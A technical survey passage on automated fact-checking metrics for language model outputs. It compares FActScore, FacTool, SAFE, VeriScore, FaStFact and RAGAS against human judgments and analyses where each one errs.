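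Labeling claims at random gives every model a score of about 50%. People scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT fairly close to 50%, so the random scores differ from the human ones by only 7.5 and 8.3 points. With ChatGPT plus retrieval as the evaluator, the differences are 5.1 and 6.8 points, which is not much better on this measure, even though this evaluator is far better at judging individual claims.

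Random labels can't rank the systems. Both methods that Min and colleagues recommend, the LLaMA ensemble and ChatGPT with retrieval, rank the three systems correctly. But the LLaMA ensemble shrinks PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 3, and ChatGPT with retrieval shrinks it to 7. LLaMA with retrieval, which produced the 0.1-point error, wrongly ranks ChatGPT above PerplexityAI.

#### Single claims and single biographies

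ChatGPT with retrieval has the highest F1 score for finding unsupported claims from all three subject models. Most of its mistakes are accepting unsupported claims, so its estimates are too high. It is still a better choice than the LLaMA ensemble for developers who want to find the wrong claims in an answer, even though the ensemble has a smaller error on two of the average scores.

More than half of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies were unsupported, so a method can get a high F1 score on them without judging claims well. Labeling every claim unsupported scores 71.4, higher than LLaMA without context or nonparametric probability alone. PerplexityAI made fewer unsupported claims, and the best method reaches only 65.8 on its biographies. These tests also used claims that human annotators had corrected, splitting 18% of InstructGPT's original claims and merging 34%, so the full pipeline,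 which uses uncorrected claims, probably does worse.

Most of the remaining errors come from retrieval. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. To establish that an actor did not appear in a film, for instance, a verifier may have to read the whole page. In another 17%, irrelevant passages distracted the verifier from the relevant one. Current models can read a whole Wikipedia page at once, which should prevent many errors of the first kind.

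Scores for single biographies are much less accurate than the averages suggest. Shafayat and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and ran it on 44 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min's annotators had scored. The average estimate was 64.0%, only 1.4 points above the average human score of 62.6%. But the errors for single biographies had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so an estimate of 47% or 73% would be common for a biography that people scored at 60%. The estimates also varied only about half as much as the human scores, so the worst biographies tend to score too high and the best too low.

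### Reruns with open models

The original estimator is now hard to reproduce because InstructGPT is deprecated and the first LLaMA model's weights are difficult to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rewrote the program to work with any model from Hugging Face, a public model library, and tested four open models as verifiers on the 2023 human data.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Average error |
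|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 18.5 |

Gemma's average error is about the same as that of the two recommended methods from 2023. All four verifiers rank the three systems correctly, even Olmo, whose estimates are up to 25 points too high, so ranking three widely spaced systems correctly is weak evidence that a verifier is accurate.

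Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo to split texts into claims and Gemma to verify them, and scored biographies by ten models from Min and colleagues' larger unlabelled set. Their scores correlated with those of both original estimators at more than 0.99. They ranked the models in the same order as the original ChatGPT-based estimator, whereas the LLaMA ensemble had instead put ChatGPT half a point above GPT-4.

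The estimators' absolute scores differ widely. On the same biographies, GPT-4 gets 73.1% from the original ChatGPT-based estimator, 59.9% from the LLaMA ensemble and 50.1% from OpenFActScore. The correlation can still be 0.99 because the ten models range from very weak to fairly strong. StableLM 7B, for example, scored 17% where GPT-4 scored 73%. The correlation is weak evidence that the estimators can rank two models that are a few points apart, and they rank the closest pair of top models differently.

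The new splitter is probably responsible for much of the drop. Gemma scored ChatGPT at 60.0% with the human-corrected claims, close to the human score, but at 46.5% with Olmo's claims on the larger set. The different choice of people doesn't seem to explain the drop, since both original estimators scored ChatGPT slightly higher on the larger set than on the smaller one. Lage and Ostermann had checked Olmo's claims by comparing each one with the most similar human-corrected claim, so repeated claims would not have counted against the splitter.

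A FActScore of 60% means little unless it is reported with the splitter, verifier and knowledge source used, and scores from different versions of the program are not comparable.

### Facts that the page leaves out

FActScore counts a true claim as an error if the source doesn't contain it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three, one of them about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. They concluded that Wikipedia covers people well. But with only 30 claims, the share of such claims that have support elsewhere on the web could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

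Wikipedia's coverage is worse for other subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, lists more than 426,000 rivers, but fewer than a tenth have an English Wikipedia page, and more than half of those pages are stubs, which editors have marked as too short. Braslavski and colleagues left out the stubs because they contain too little to check an answer against. Even without the stubs, GPT-5 scored 74% to 88% on the most-viewed items in the three categories and only 50% to 63% on the least-viewed.

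That gap is partly due to GPT-5 knowing less about obscure rivers. Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in GPT-5's answers with the figures in Wikidata. The root-mean-square error was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though the most-viewed rivers are generally longer. FActScore adds a penalty for thin pages, and the two effects can't be separated from a score.

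Adding Wikipedia search results to the knowledge source can supply missing evidence, but it often lowered scores across the whole dataset. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall and localized flooding. The verifier rejected both claims when it had only the storm's own page, but accepted them when it also had the search results. On the most-viewed disasters, however, adding search results lowered GPT-5's score from 88% to 76%.

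That should not happen under FActScore's definition, because adding pages to a source that doesn't contradict itself can only turn unsupported claims into supported ones. The fall must therefore come from the evaluator making mistakes with the smaller source, the larger one or both. The verifier still received only five passages, so passages from the new pages could push out useful ones. It was also a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), which irrelevant passages may easily mislead. Searching beyond the subject's own page also brings in passages about other subjects with the same name. For example, English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers.

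#### Other languages

The effect of a source with little information is largest in languages with small Wikipedias. For *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024), Vu, Krumdick and colleagues hired two native speakers each of Spanish, Arabic and Bengali to check biographies by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0. For 32 people per language, the annotators judged the claims once against a single Wikipedia page and once against the whole internet. The last column shows the estimator's score, using Gemini Pro as the verifier and eight passages from the page.

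| Biographies | People, one Wikipedia page | People, whole internet | Estimator, one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Gemini | 75.3% | 82.9% | 63.3% |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.3% | 72.8% |
| Arabic, Gemini | 60.9% | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 81.9% | 90.5% | 73.7% |
| Bengali, Gemini | 57.8% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 61.2% | 97.5% | 53.0% |

Human annotators judged 39% of GPT-4's Bengali claims to be errors when checking them against one page, but fewer than 3% when checking them against the internet. Because people made these judgments, a better verifier would not close the gap. Using only one page also hides most of the difference between the two models, which falls from 15 points with the internet to 3 points with one page. Giving the estimator 20 passages instead of eight helped somewhat, raising its score for GPT-4's Bengali texts from 53.0% to 63.5%.

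English Wikipedia was a better source than Bengali Wikipedia, even for people known mainly in Bengali-speaking regions. For locally popular people in Spanish- and Arabic-speaking regions, the Spanish and Arabic editions were better than the English one, so a developer can't pick one edition for every subject.

Shafayat and colleagues found that the estimator's error grew as the Wikipedia article got shorter. They looked for people with especially long articles in each language, but the Swahili articles still averaged only 866 words after translation, compared with 5,003 for the English articles on the same people. Pooling articles from several European languages brought the average error close to zero.

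They recommend translating the text into English and checking it against English Wikipedia. In a test with eight languages, the average error stayed within 4 points and the correlation with human scores was between 0.80 and 0.84. This test is easier than real use because the texts were English biographies that GPT-4 had translated into the other languages. It shows that translation reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show whether English Wikipedia covers what a model would write in Korean about a local politician.

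Translating both the FActScore claims and the pages into the target language instead gave a larger error. When Braslavski and colleagues translated them into Chinese, the estimated score was 53.9%, compared with a human score of 61.7%. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) used an even simpler check, in which a text served as its own knowledge source. This should always give a score of 100%, but the score was sometimes lower.

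A stronger verifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vu and colleagues found that GPT-4 as verifier gave scores well above the human ones, while Gemini Pro's were too low. In 100 of the 180 disagreements they examined between GPT-4 and the annotators, GPT-4's verdict did not follow from the page but was correct according to other sources. GPT-4 had apparently used its own knowledge. These verdicts count as errors under FActScore's definition, although a user who wants to know whether a claim is true might prefer them.

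### Specialist text

Min and colleagues tested one specialist field by asking ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on natural language processing and checking the summaries against the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers in the field. The program estimated a score of 73.6%, which was 7.4 points above the human score of 66.2%. Ten summaries are too few to show much more than that the program runs on other material.

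Medical answers cause problems with splitting text into claims as well as with the knowledge source. Huang and colleagues took doctors' replies to patients on Reddit, had a language model expand them, and ran FActScore's splitter on the results. In three answers they labelled by hand, only 14 of the 75 claims were valid. The others included remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor", advice missing its conditions, and repetitions. Their own prompt produced 28 valid claims out of 39. The sample is very small and the labellers had designed the competing method, but the failures are what one would expect from a prompt written for biographies.

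Wikipedia was also a poor source for these claims. Huang and colleagues removed it from their collection of medical texts because the search sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television shows. They report that the final score varied significantly with the choice of source, splitter and verifier.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, compared FActScore with their own method, which looks up how the terms in a claim are connected in a database of 3.4 million medical concepts. Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions. The new method's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, higher than FActScore's. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the clinicians rated at most 48 different answers, some of them official ones. FActScore's scores for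 Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini also did not differ significantly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. That is a fault only if the two models really differ on MedQA, a claim Zhou and colleagues took from earlier work.

A patient's own record is a more natural fixed source, since a summary of a hospital stay should contain only what the record supports. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes an evaluator that checks such summaries claim by claim. Five clinicians reviewed 20 of its verdicts and agreed with 19, or 95% (95% confidence interval 76% to 99%). The evaluator had accepted half of the 20 claims and rejected the other half. Ordinary summaries would have a different mix, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of agreement on them.

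Even with the right record, clinicians often disagree about which claims to reject. In *VeriFact* (2025), they agreed on 88.5% of the claims from summaries written by a language model, but on only 34% of those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Part of that drop occurs because the second group excludes every claim that all the clinicians accepted. Still, this much disagreement makes FActScore's assumption that support is beyond dispute hard to maintain for medical records.

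## Checking claims with web search and other tools: FacTool and its successors

FacTool gathers new evidence for each claim, whereas FActScore can only confirm what its fixed source contains. Chern and colleagues built FacTool in 2023 for four tasks. It uses a different tool for each kind of text but always follows the same five steps: extract the claims, turn each claim into queries, send the queries to a tool, collect the results, and decide whether they agree with the claim.

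### The procedure for each task

For ordinary questions, ChatGPT extracts the claims, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes two Google queries for each. The prompt specifies skeptical queries, so a claim that Bill Gates runs Twitter leads to a search for who runs Twitter. Google returns short snippets from the top pages, sometimes with an answer box. The verifier reasons step by step from these results and labels the claim true or false, with no third label for inconclusive evidence.

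For code, the whole program counts as one claim. The model writes three test inputs and its own three solutions to the problem. FacTool runs the three solutions on each input and treats the most common output as correct. The program passes if it gives that output every time. This fails when the generated solutions share a mistake, as in one problem about converting numbers to binary, where all of them handled zero wrongly. The tests can also be too narrow. In another problem, every test input was lowercase, so no test could reveal a mistake with capital letters.

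For math problems, FacTool treats each calculation in the solution as a claim, and the model writes a line of Python to check it. The solution fails if any calculation is wrong.

To check a citation in a literature review, FacTool treats the paper's title, year and authors as the claim and searches Google Scholar for the title. The title and year must match the result exactly, apart from capitalization, and a language model checks that the listed authors are among the paper's real authors.

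### Results against self-checking

Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with self-checking, in which the same model looks for errors in a claim without tools. They tried self-checking with and without worked examples. The table shows the better of the two results for GPT-4, along with the accuracy of giving every claim the same verdict.

| Task | Correct claims | Same verdict for all | GPT-4 checking itself | FacTool with GPT-4 | FacTool with GPT-4, whole answers |
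|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 177 of 233 | 76.0% | 79.8% | 84.1% | 78% |
| Code | 109 of 164 | 66.5% | 77.4% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Math | 246 of 284 | 86.6% | 92.6% | 98.2% | 78% |
| Citations | 33 of 186 | 82.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% | 99% |

The largest difference is on citations. ChatGPT had written the reviews, and most of its citations were wrong. GPT-4 without tools accepted many of these. Its accuracy was 35.8% without worked examples and 44.8% with them, and in the better run only 23% of the citations it accepted were correct. FacTool rejected all 153 wrong citations and accepted 30 of the 33 correct ones.

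A verifier can check decisively whether a citation is real by looking up its title, year and authors in Google Scholar. This is hard to judge from memory because an invented title can sound just like a real one. Prose claims rarely have such a decisive test. For example, one claim that caused errors was that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies. To check it, a verifier has to decide what "all over the world" requires, find relevant pages and judge whether they provide enough evidence.

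Even in the citation test, how far FacTool's rejections can be trusted depends on how common fabrication is. FacTool rejected some correct citations because of abbreviated titles and failed author matches. These mistakes did little harm when 82% of the citations were wrong, but if 95% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, about 63% of the citations FacTool rejected would be correct. The test also doesn't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it.

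#### Question answering

The accuracy and F1 scores on questions are misleading. The table below gives the claim counts behind them, calculated from the published rates. It uses the more accurate of the two self-check prompts for each model.

| Evaluator | True claims accepted (of 177) | False claims caught (of 56) | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 177 | 0 | 76.0% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
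| ChatGPT checking itself | 160 | 16 | 75.5% | 84.9% | 59.5% |
| FacTool with ChatGPT | 130 | 43 | 74.3% | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4 checking itself | 152 | 34 | 79.8% | 86.6% | 73.3% |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 151 | 45 | 84.1% | 89.1% | 82.8% |

FacTool with ChatGPT has lower accuracy and F1 than accepting every claim. But it caught 43 of the 56 false claims, compared with 16 when ChatGPT checked itself. It also rejected 47 true claims, so more than half of its rejections were wrong. With GPT-4, adding search caught 11 more false claims and rejected one more true claim. These counts are small and come from 50 answers that Chern and colleagues labeled themselves.

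Some errors happened even though the search had found good evidence. ChatGPT rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, and in the same reply cited evidence that a man in San Francisco had created it. GPT-4 misjudged whether Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, although the search snippets were sufficient to decide. In another case, the sources seemed to conflict because some gave Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter and others as 1.326, which rounds to 1.33.

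### From claims to whole answers

FacTool fails a whole answer if it rejects any one claim, so correct answers with more claims are more likely to fail. With GPT-4, it accepted 85% of true claims. Answers had 4.7 claims on average, so about 48% of correct answers should pass if errors are independent. In fact, 14 of 23 (61%) passed, perhaps because the correct answers were shorter or the errors were concentrated in a few answers. With the same 85% acceptance rate and independent errors, a correct answer with 20 claims would pass only 4% of the time.

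Wrong answers rarely get through, because catching one false claim is enough. FacTool accepted only 2 of the 27 wrong answers.

In math, FacTool with GPT-4 caught all 38 wrong calculations but accepted 20 of the 53 wrong solutions, because a solution can use correct arithmetic to solve the wrong problem. In one example, every second glass in a shop costs 60% of the full price of $5, but ChatGPT ignored the discount and multiplied the total number of glasses by $5. FacTool checked only the multiplication.

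Chern and colleagues also used FacTool to compare five chatbots on 60 prompts. Claude-v1 had a higher share of correct claims than Bard, 64% to 61% after weighting by task, but Bard had more fully correct answers, 20 to 16. FacTool misjudged 22% of whole prose answers in the earlier test, so a difference of four answers is weak evidence of which chatbot was more accurate.

### SAFE and the "superhuman" dispute

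In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes five Google queries by default, getting the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. DailyAI reported that this model was GPT-3.5-turbo.

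According to VentureBeat, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. Wei and colleagues described this as superhuman performance and said SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human annotation. If every label that SAFE and the annotators agreed on was correct, SAFE would be right on about 93% of claims and the annotators on at most 79%.

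Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a test against expert fact-checkers.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the annotators and SAFE were doing different tasks. The human labels came from Min and colleagues' biography data, in which annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim. Wei and colleagues settled the 100 disagreements themselves, using the whole internet. An annotator who correctly marked a true claim as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention it would therefore be counted as wrong. The result shows that SAFE's verdicts were often closer to the truth than the old labels were, but not that SAFE would be more accurate than the same annotators if they could also use Google.

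In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet, and treated the majority label as correct. SAFE agreed with that label on 84.5% of claims, which is clearly better than FActScore's 70.0% but below the 93% that would be possible based on the DeepMind figures.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%. It checks each claim against a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. It took 7 minutes and cost 7 cents per answer, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFE's lower agreement to snippets that lack context and to repeated searches that return duplicates and distracting pages.

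BAFE's second step can accept a true claim that the first step rejected because Wikipedia omits it, but it can't reject a false claim that the first step accepted. This design suits text that is mostly true. BAFE accepted 90% to 95% of the claims in biographies by GPT-4o. If a similar share of the 786 test claims were true, an evaluator that accepted every claim would agree with the annotators about as often as BAFE does.

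Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact's staff had rated on a six-point scale. As the title suggests, the models did poorly without curated evidence. Rating political claims on a six-point scale is harder than SAFE's task, so this test doesn't settle the dispute either.

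### Cheaper checkers

Later methods mostly try to reduce computation and time. VeriScore, the method that extracts only verifiable claims, runs one search per claim. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore makes about 60 model and search calls and takes around 100 seconds for a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriFastScore instead searches once per sentence and puts all the snippets into one prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on VeriScore's output, then lists the claims with their verdicts in a single call. The new method is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore.

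VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. GPT-4o, prompted with three examples for the same task, reached only 0.33 for single answers. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human judgments, so VeriFastScore can reproduce VeriScore's mistakes and still correlate highly with it. The two also agreed on individual claims much less than the correlations suggest, as VeriFastScore missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave the opposite verdict on another 18%.

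The score itself combines factual precision with the number of claims. If an answer has $n$ verifiable claims, of which $S$ are supported, and $K$ is the median number of claims across answers, then

$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\!\left(1,\frac{n}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The second term stops a model from getting a high score with one safe sentence. With $K=20$, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.40, while an answer with 20 claims, eight of them unsupported, scores 0.75. Rajendhran and colleagues call $R$ factual recall, but it measures the number of claims rather than completeness, since any 20 claims give the maximum $R$. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) describe splitting, searching and verifying as the dominant approach to long answers. They criticize work in this area for paying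 too little attention to whether an answer contains what it should.

*FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of searches by having the model first judge each claim from its own knowledge and searching only if the model is unsure. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which used FaStFact to check summaries, describes a confidence threshold of 0.995 for skipping the search. For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages instead of relying on snippets. Wan and colleagues report that it agreed with human evaluation better than existing methods did. The risk is that claims the model is confidently wrong about are never checked against evidence.

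Wang and colleagues compared these methods with their own ElementCheck on three sets of labeled sentences. All of them used GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which has its own model. Coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict, and balanced accuracy is calculated only on those sentences. The search counts come from the largest set.

| Method | Searches per answer | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
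|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| VeriFastScore | 19.6 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStFact | 4.7 | 44.1% | 59.1% |

SAFE ran the most searches but did barely better than chance. That is compatible with its 84.5% agreement in Zhao and colleagues' test if most of the claims there were true. Using a newer model, GPT-5.1, didn't change much for the older methods. VeriScore's balanced accuracy was 63.7% and FaStFact's 62.6%, although FaStFact's coverage rose to 74%.

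The test may favor ElementCheck because it judges sentences, while the other methods judge rewritten claims. Wang and colleagues matched those claims back to sentences by textual similarity, which would lose some verdicts. Still, FaStFact had a lower balanced accuracy than VeriScore (65% compared with 74%) even on the sentences that both covered, which came from FaStFact's own benchmark.

### How search results change the verdict

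Giving the verifier more text doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues varied the evidence in a version of ElementCheck that searched once. GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of the unsupported sentences with 10 snippets, 11% with 20 snippets, and 9% with passages from full web pages. Raw accuracy stayed between 77% and 80% because about 81% of the sentences were supported. A longer list of results is probably more likely to include something that resembles the claim, which a weak verifier may accept as support.

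Where the evidence comes from may matter less than how noisy it is. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search and reported correlations with the original of 0.93 for the number of supported claims per answer and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. These correlations don't guarantee that the two versions agree on individual claims, because longer answers tend to have more claims of both kinds.

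Poor search results can make a fact-checker less accurate than it would be with no search at all. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested two Llama models with and without retrieved evidence. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with web evidence, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 31% to 53% with evidence. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with 394,000 scientific abstracts, the same model's accuracy fell from 53% to 28%, below the 35% expected from random guessing. The top 20 search results included only 18% of the relevant abstracts. The model may well have answered "not enough information", which would be a fair verdict on the abstracts it received but the wrong label for the claim. A frontier closed-weight model also did worse with retrieved evidence.

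When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by annotators, the Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across four datasets. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that a small Qwen model checked claims less accurately when the evidence was harder to find. The model checked 293 claims, first with small collections of relevant passages and then with the full sources, including about 21 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full sources. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or run its own searches did not restore the lost accuracy.

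In the Wikipedia tests, the loss came from claims that the source could neither confirm nor refute. A search through millions of passages almost always returns something on the subject, and the model probably treated some of it as decisive. With the small collections, search was no longer the problem, because the system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them.

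#### Conflicting and missing evidence

The evaluators differ in how they handle claims that web search neither confirms nor refutes. FacTool has to label them true or false. VeriScore and BAFE count them as unsupported, which penalizes a model for stating obscure facts. *FactBench* (2024) includes an evaluator with a separate "undecidable" label. This reflects the evidence more accurately, but the developer still has to decide how such claims affect the score.

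Conflicting pages are harder to handle. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Google sometimes returned both supporting and contradicting passages for the same claim, which made verdicts flip. *FactReasoner* (2025) replaces the single prompt with a probabilistic model of how the claims and retrieved texts support or contradict each other. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a checking agent written rules taken from professional fact-checkers. The rules rank sources in four tiers, require a search for counter-evidence and explain how to treat an absence of evidence.

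Ranking sources by authority should help when an unreliable page contradicts a reliable one. It could make the check less accurate when the most authoritative source is out of date, such as a museum's website that still shows last year's ticket price.

Search results also depend on the wording of the query and the day of the search. Only 17% of the pages that Rajendhran and colleagues found by searching for claims also turned up when they searched for the original sentences. With live search, the same answer can get a different score a month later, so developers comparing two versions of a system should save the pages or run both checks at the same time. *VeriFact*, a web-based evaluator unrelated to the medical one of the same name, comes with a benchmark that stores complete web pages so that later tests can use the same evidence.

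## Checking an answer against the passages it was written from: RAGAS

RAGAS checks an answer against the passages that the system retrieved to write it, rather than searching for new evidence as FacTool does, so the faithfulness score takes only two calls to a language model. This also avoids FActScore's main source of error, because the verifier receives every passage that the subject model had. But the faithfulness score can't detect when those passages are wrong, as with the museum's old price list, or off topic.

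### The three scores

The first prompt gives a language model the question and the answer and asks for a list of statements, $S$. The second gives it the retrieved passages and the whole list, and asks for a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each statement. If $V$ is the set of statements that the model judges supported, faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

An answer with four statements, three of them supported, scores 0.75. Scores are coarser for short answers. An answer with two statements can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, so one mistaken verdict changes the score by 0.5. If the system replies that it doesn't know, there may be no statements to check, and the score is undefined.

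Es and colleagues added two other scores. For answer relevance, a language model reads only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it could be answering. An embedding model turns these questions $q_i$ and the original question $q$ into vectors, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$AR=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}(q,q_i)$$

By design, this score does not measure whether an answer is true. If someone asks when a bridge opened, an LLM would generate the same question from "The bridge opened in 1932" as from "The bridge opened in 1832", so both answers would get about the same score.

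Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that a language model picks out as useful for answering the question. The score is lower when the search returns a lot of irrelevant text. The prompt also instructs the model to return "Insufficient Information" if the question can't be answered from the passages, which can reveal a failed search.

The Ragas library has since grown, and some of its metrics need a reference answer. *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework* (Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) used version 0.3.3, in which the "factual correctness" metric compares the response with a reference. Context recall also needs a reference. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, computes it as the share of statements in the reference answer that the retrieved passages support. A developer without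 reference answers can therefore use faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance, but not factual correctness or context recall.

### An easy first test

Es and colleagues tested their scores on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote one question per page, based on the page's introduction, then answered it twice, once with the introduction in the prompt and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair. They agreed about 95% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

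RAGAS gave the higher faithfulness score to the answer the annotators chose 95% of the time. ChatGPT's choices matched the annotators' 72% of the time when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and only 54% of the time when it picked the better answer directly. Splitting the answer into statements clearly helped a model of that generation.

With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for RAGAS's result runs from about 85% to 98%. The bigger problem is that the answers being compared were easy to tell apart. The events happened after ChatGPT's reported training cutoff, so without the page it could only guess, stay vague or decline to answer. In practice, a RAG system writes every answer from retrieved passages, and the developer needs to find the answer that misreads a sentence or adds an unsupported date.

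Comparing pairs also hides errors in the scores. RAGAS matches the annotators on a pair even if it gives the good answer 0.5 and the bad one 0.4. WikiEval therefore doesn't show what score an answer needs before a developer should trust it.

WikiEval also could not measure how often faithful answers are wrong. Each question came from the same text that served as its context, so the passages were always the right ones, and an answer faithful to them was almost certainly correct.

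The other two scores did worse, even on WikiEval. Answer relevance matched the annotators on 78% of pairs in which one answer was deliberately incomplete. Context relevance, the score that could reveal a failed search, was the least accurate. It matched them on 70% of pairs in which one context included extra sentences, mostly from linked pages. ChatGPT often failed to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts.

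### A test with known answers

Li and colleagues tested RAGAS on a commercial system in which the search could fail. The system used GPT-3.5 to answer questions about a company's projects, clients and employees. Li and colleagues put some of the company's facts into a small database, queried it for the correct answers, and used GPT-4 to turn the query templates into ordinary questions. This produced 198 questions with known answers.

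RAGAS accepted 92% of the system's correct answers, but only 19% of the answers it accepted were correct. Li and colleagues also tested an adapted version of SelfCheckGPT, which sampled four more answers to each question and accepted the original only if it agreed with all four. It accepted 50% of the correct answers, and 15% of the answers it accepted were correct.

These figures look terrible for both evaluators, but they also imply that the company's system was usually wrong. Let $\pi$ be the base rate of correct answers. The correct answers that RAGAS accepted made up $0.92\pi$ of all answers and 19% of the accepted ones. RAGAS must therefore have accepted $0.92\pi/0.19$ of all answers, and that share can't exceed 1, so

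$$\pi\le\frac{0.19}{0.92}\approx 0.21$$

At least 79% of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have given a precision of at most 21%. We therefore can't judge from RAGAS's 19% precision alone whether it was good at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

That depends on the share of wrong answers it accepted:

$$b=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times 0.92\times\frac{0.81}{0.19}$$

Li and colleagues do not report the base rate, and the company's data are confidential. The table shows what their results would mean at three possible base rates.

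| Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted by RAGAS | Balanced accuracy of RAGAS | Wrong answers accepted by SelfCheck | Balanced accuracy of SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 74% | 31% | 59% |
| 15% | 69% | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 98% | 47% | 71% | 40% |

If 15% of the answers were correct, RAGAS accepted about 27 of the 30 correct answers and 116 of the 168 wrong ones, and SelfCheck did no better than chance. If more than 19% were correct, RAGAS did worse than chance. Its 92% recall is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that it reliably identifies correct answers, because it may be accepting nearly everything.

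With the error rates from the 15% row, RAGAS would have a precision of 84% on a system that answers 80% of questions correctly, barely above the 80% from accepting every answer.

The test also covers only one system, built on an old model, and many of the 198 questions reword the same few facts, so they provide less evidence than 198 unrelated questions would. Li and colleagues do not say how high a faithfulness score an answer needed to be accepted. A stricter threshold would probably have rejected more of the wrong answers, along with some correct ones.

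### How a faithful answer can be wrong

Li and colleagues suggest that the system often gave answers that fitted the retrieved passages but did not answer the question. Suppose an employee asks who the client was for the Harbour Bridge project, and the search returns a report on the Harbour Tunnel. The model replies, "The client was the Port Authority." If the splitter copies that sentence as the only statement, the tunnel report supports it, and faithfulness is 1. Answer relevance would also be high, because the reply names a client, as the question asks. Both scores would be high even if the bridge had a different client.

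Some wrong answers may instead have correctly reported that the search did not find the information. A reply that the documents do not name the client is wrong according to the database, but a verifier could fairly judge that the passages support it.

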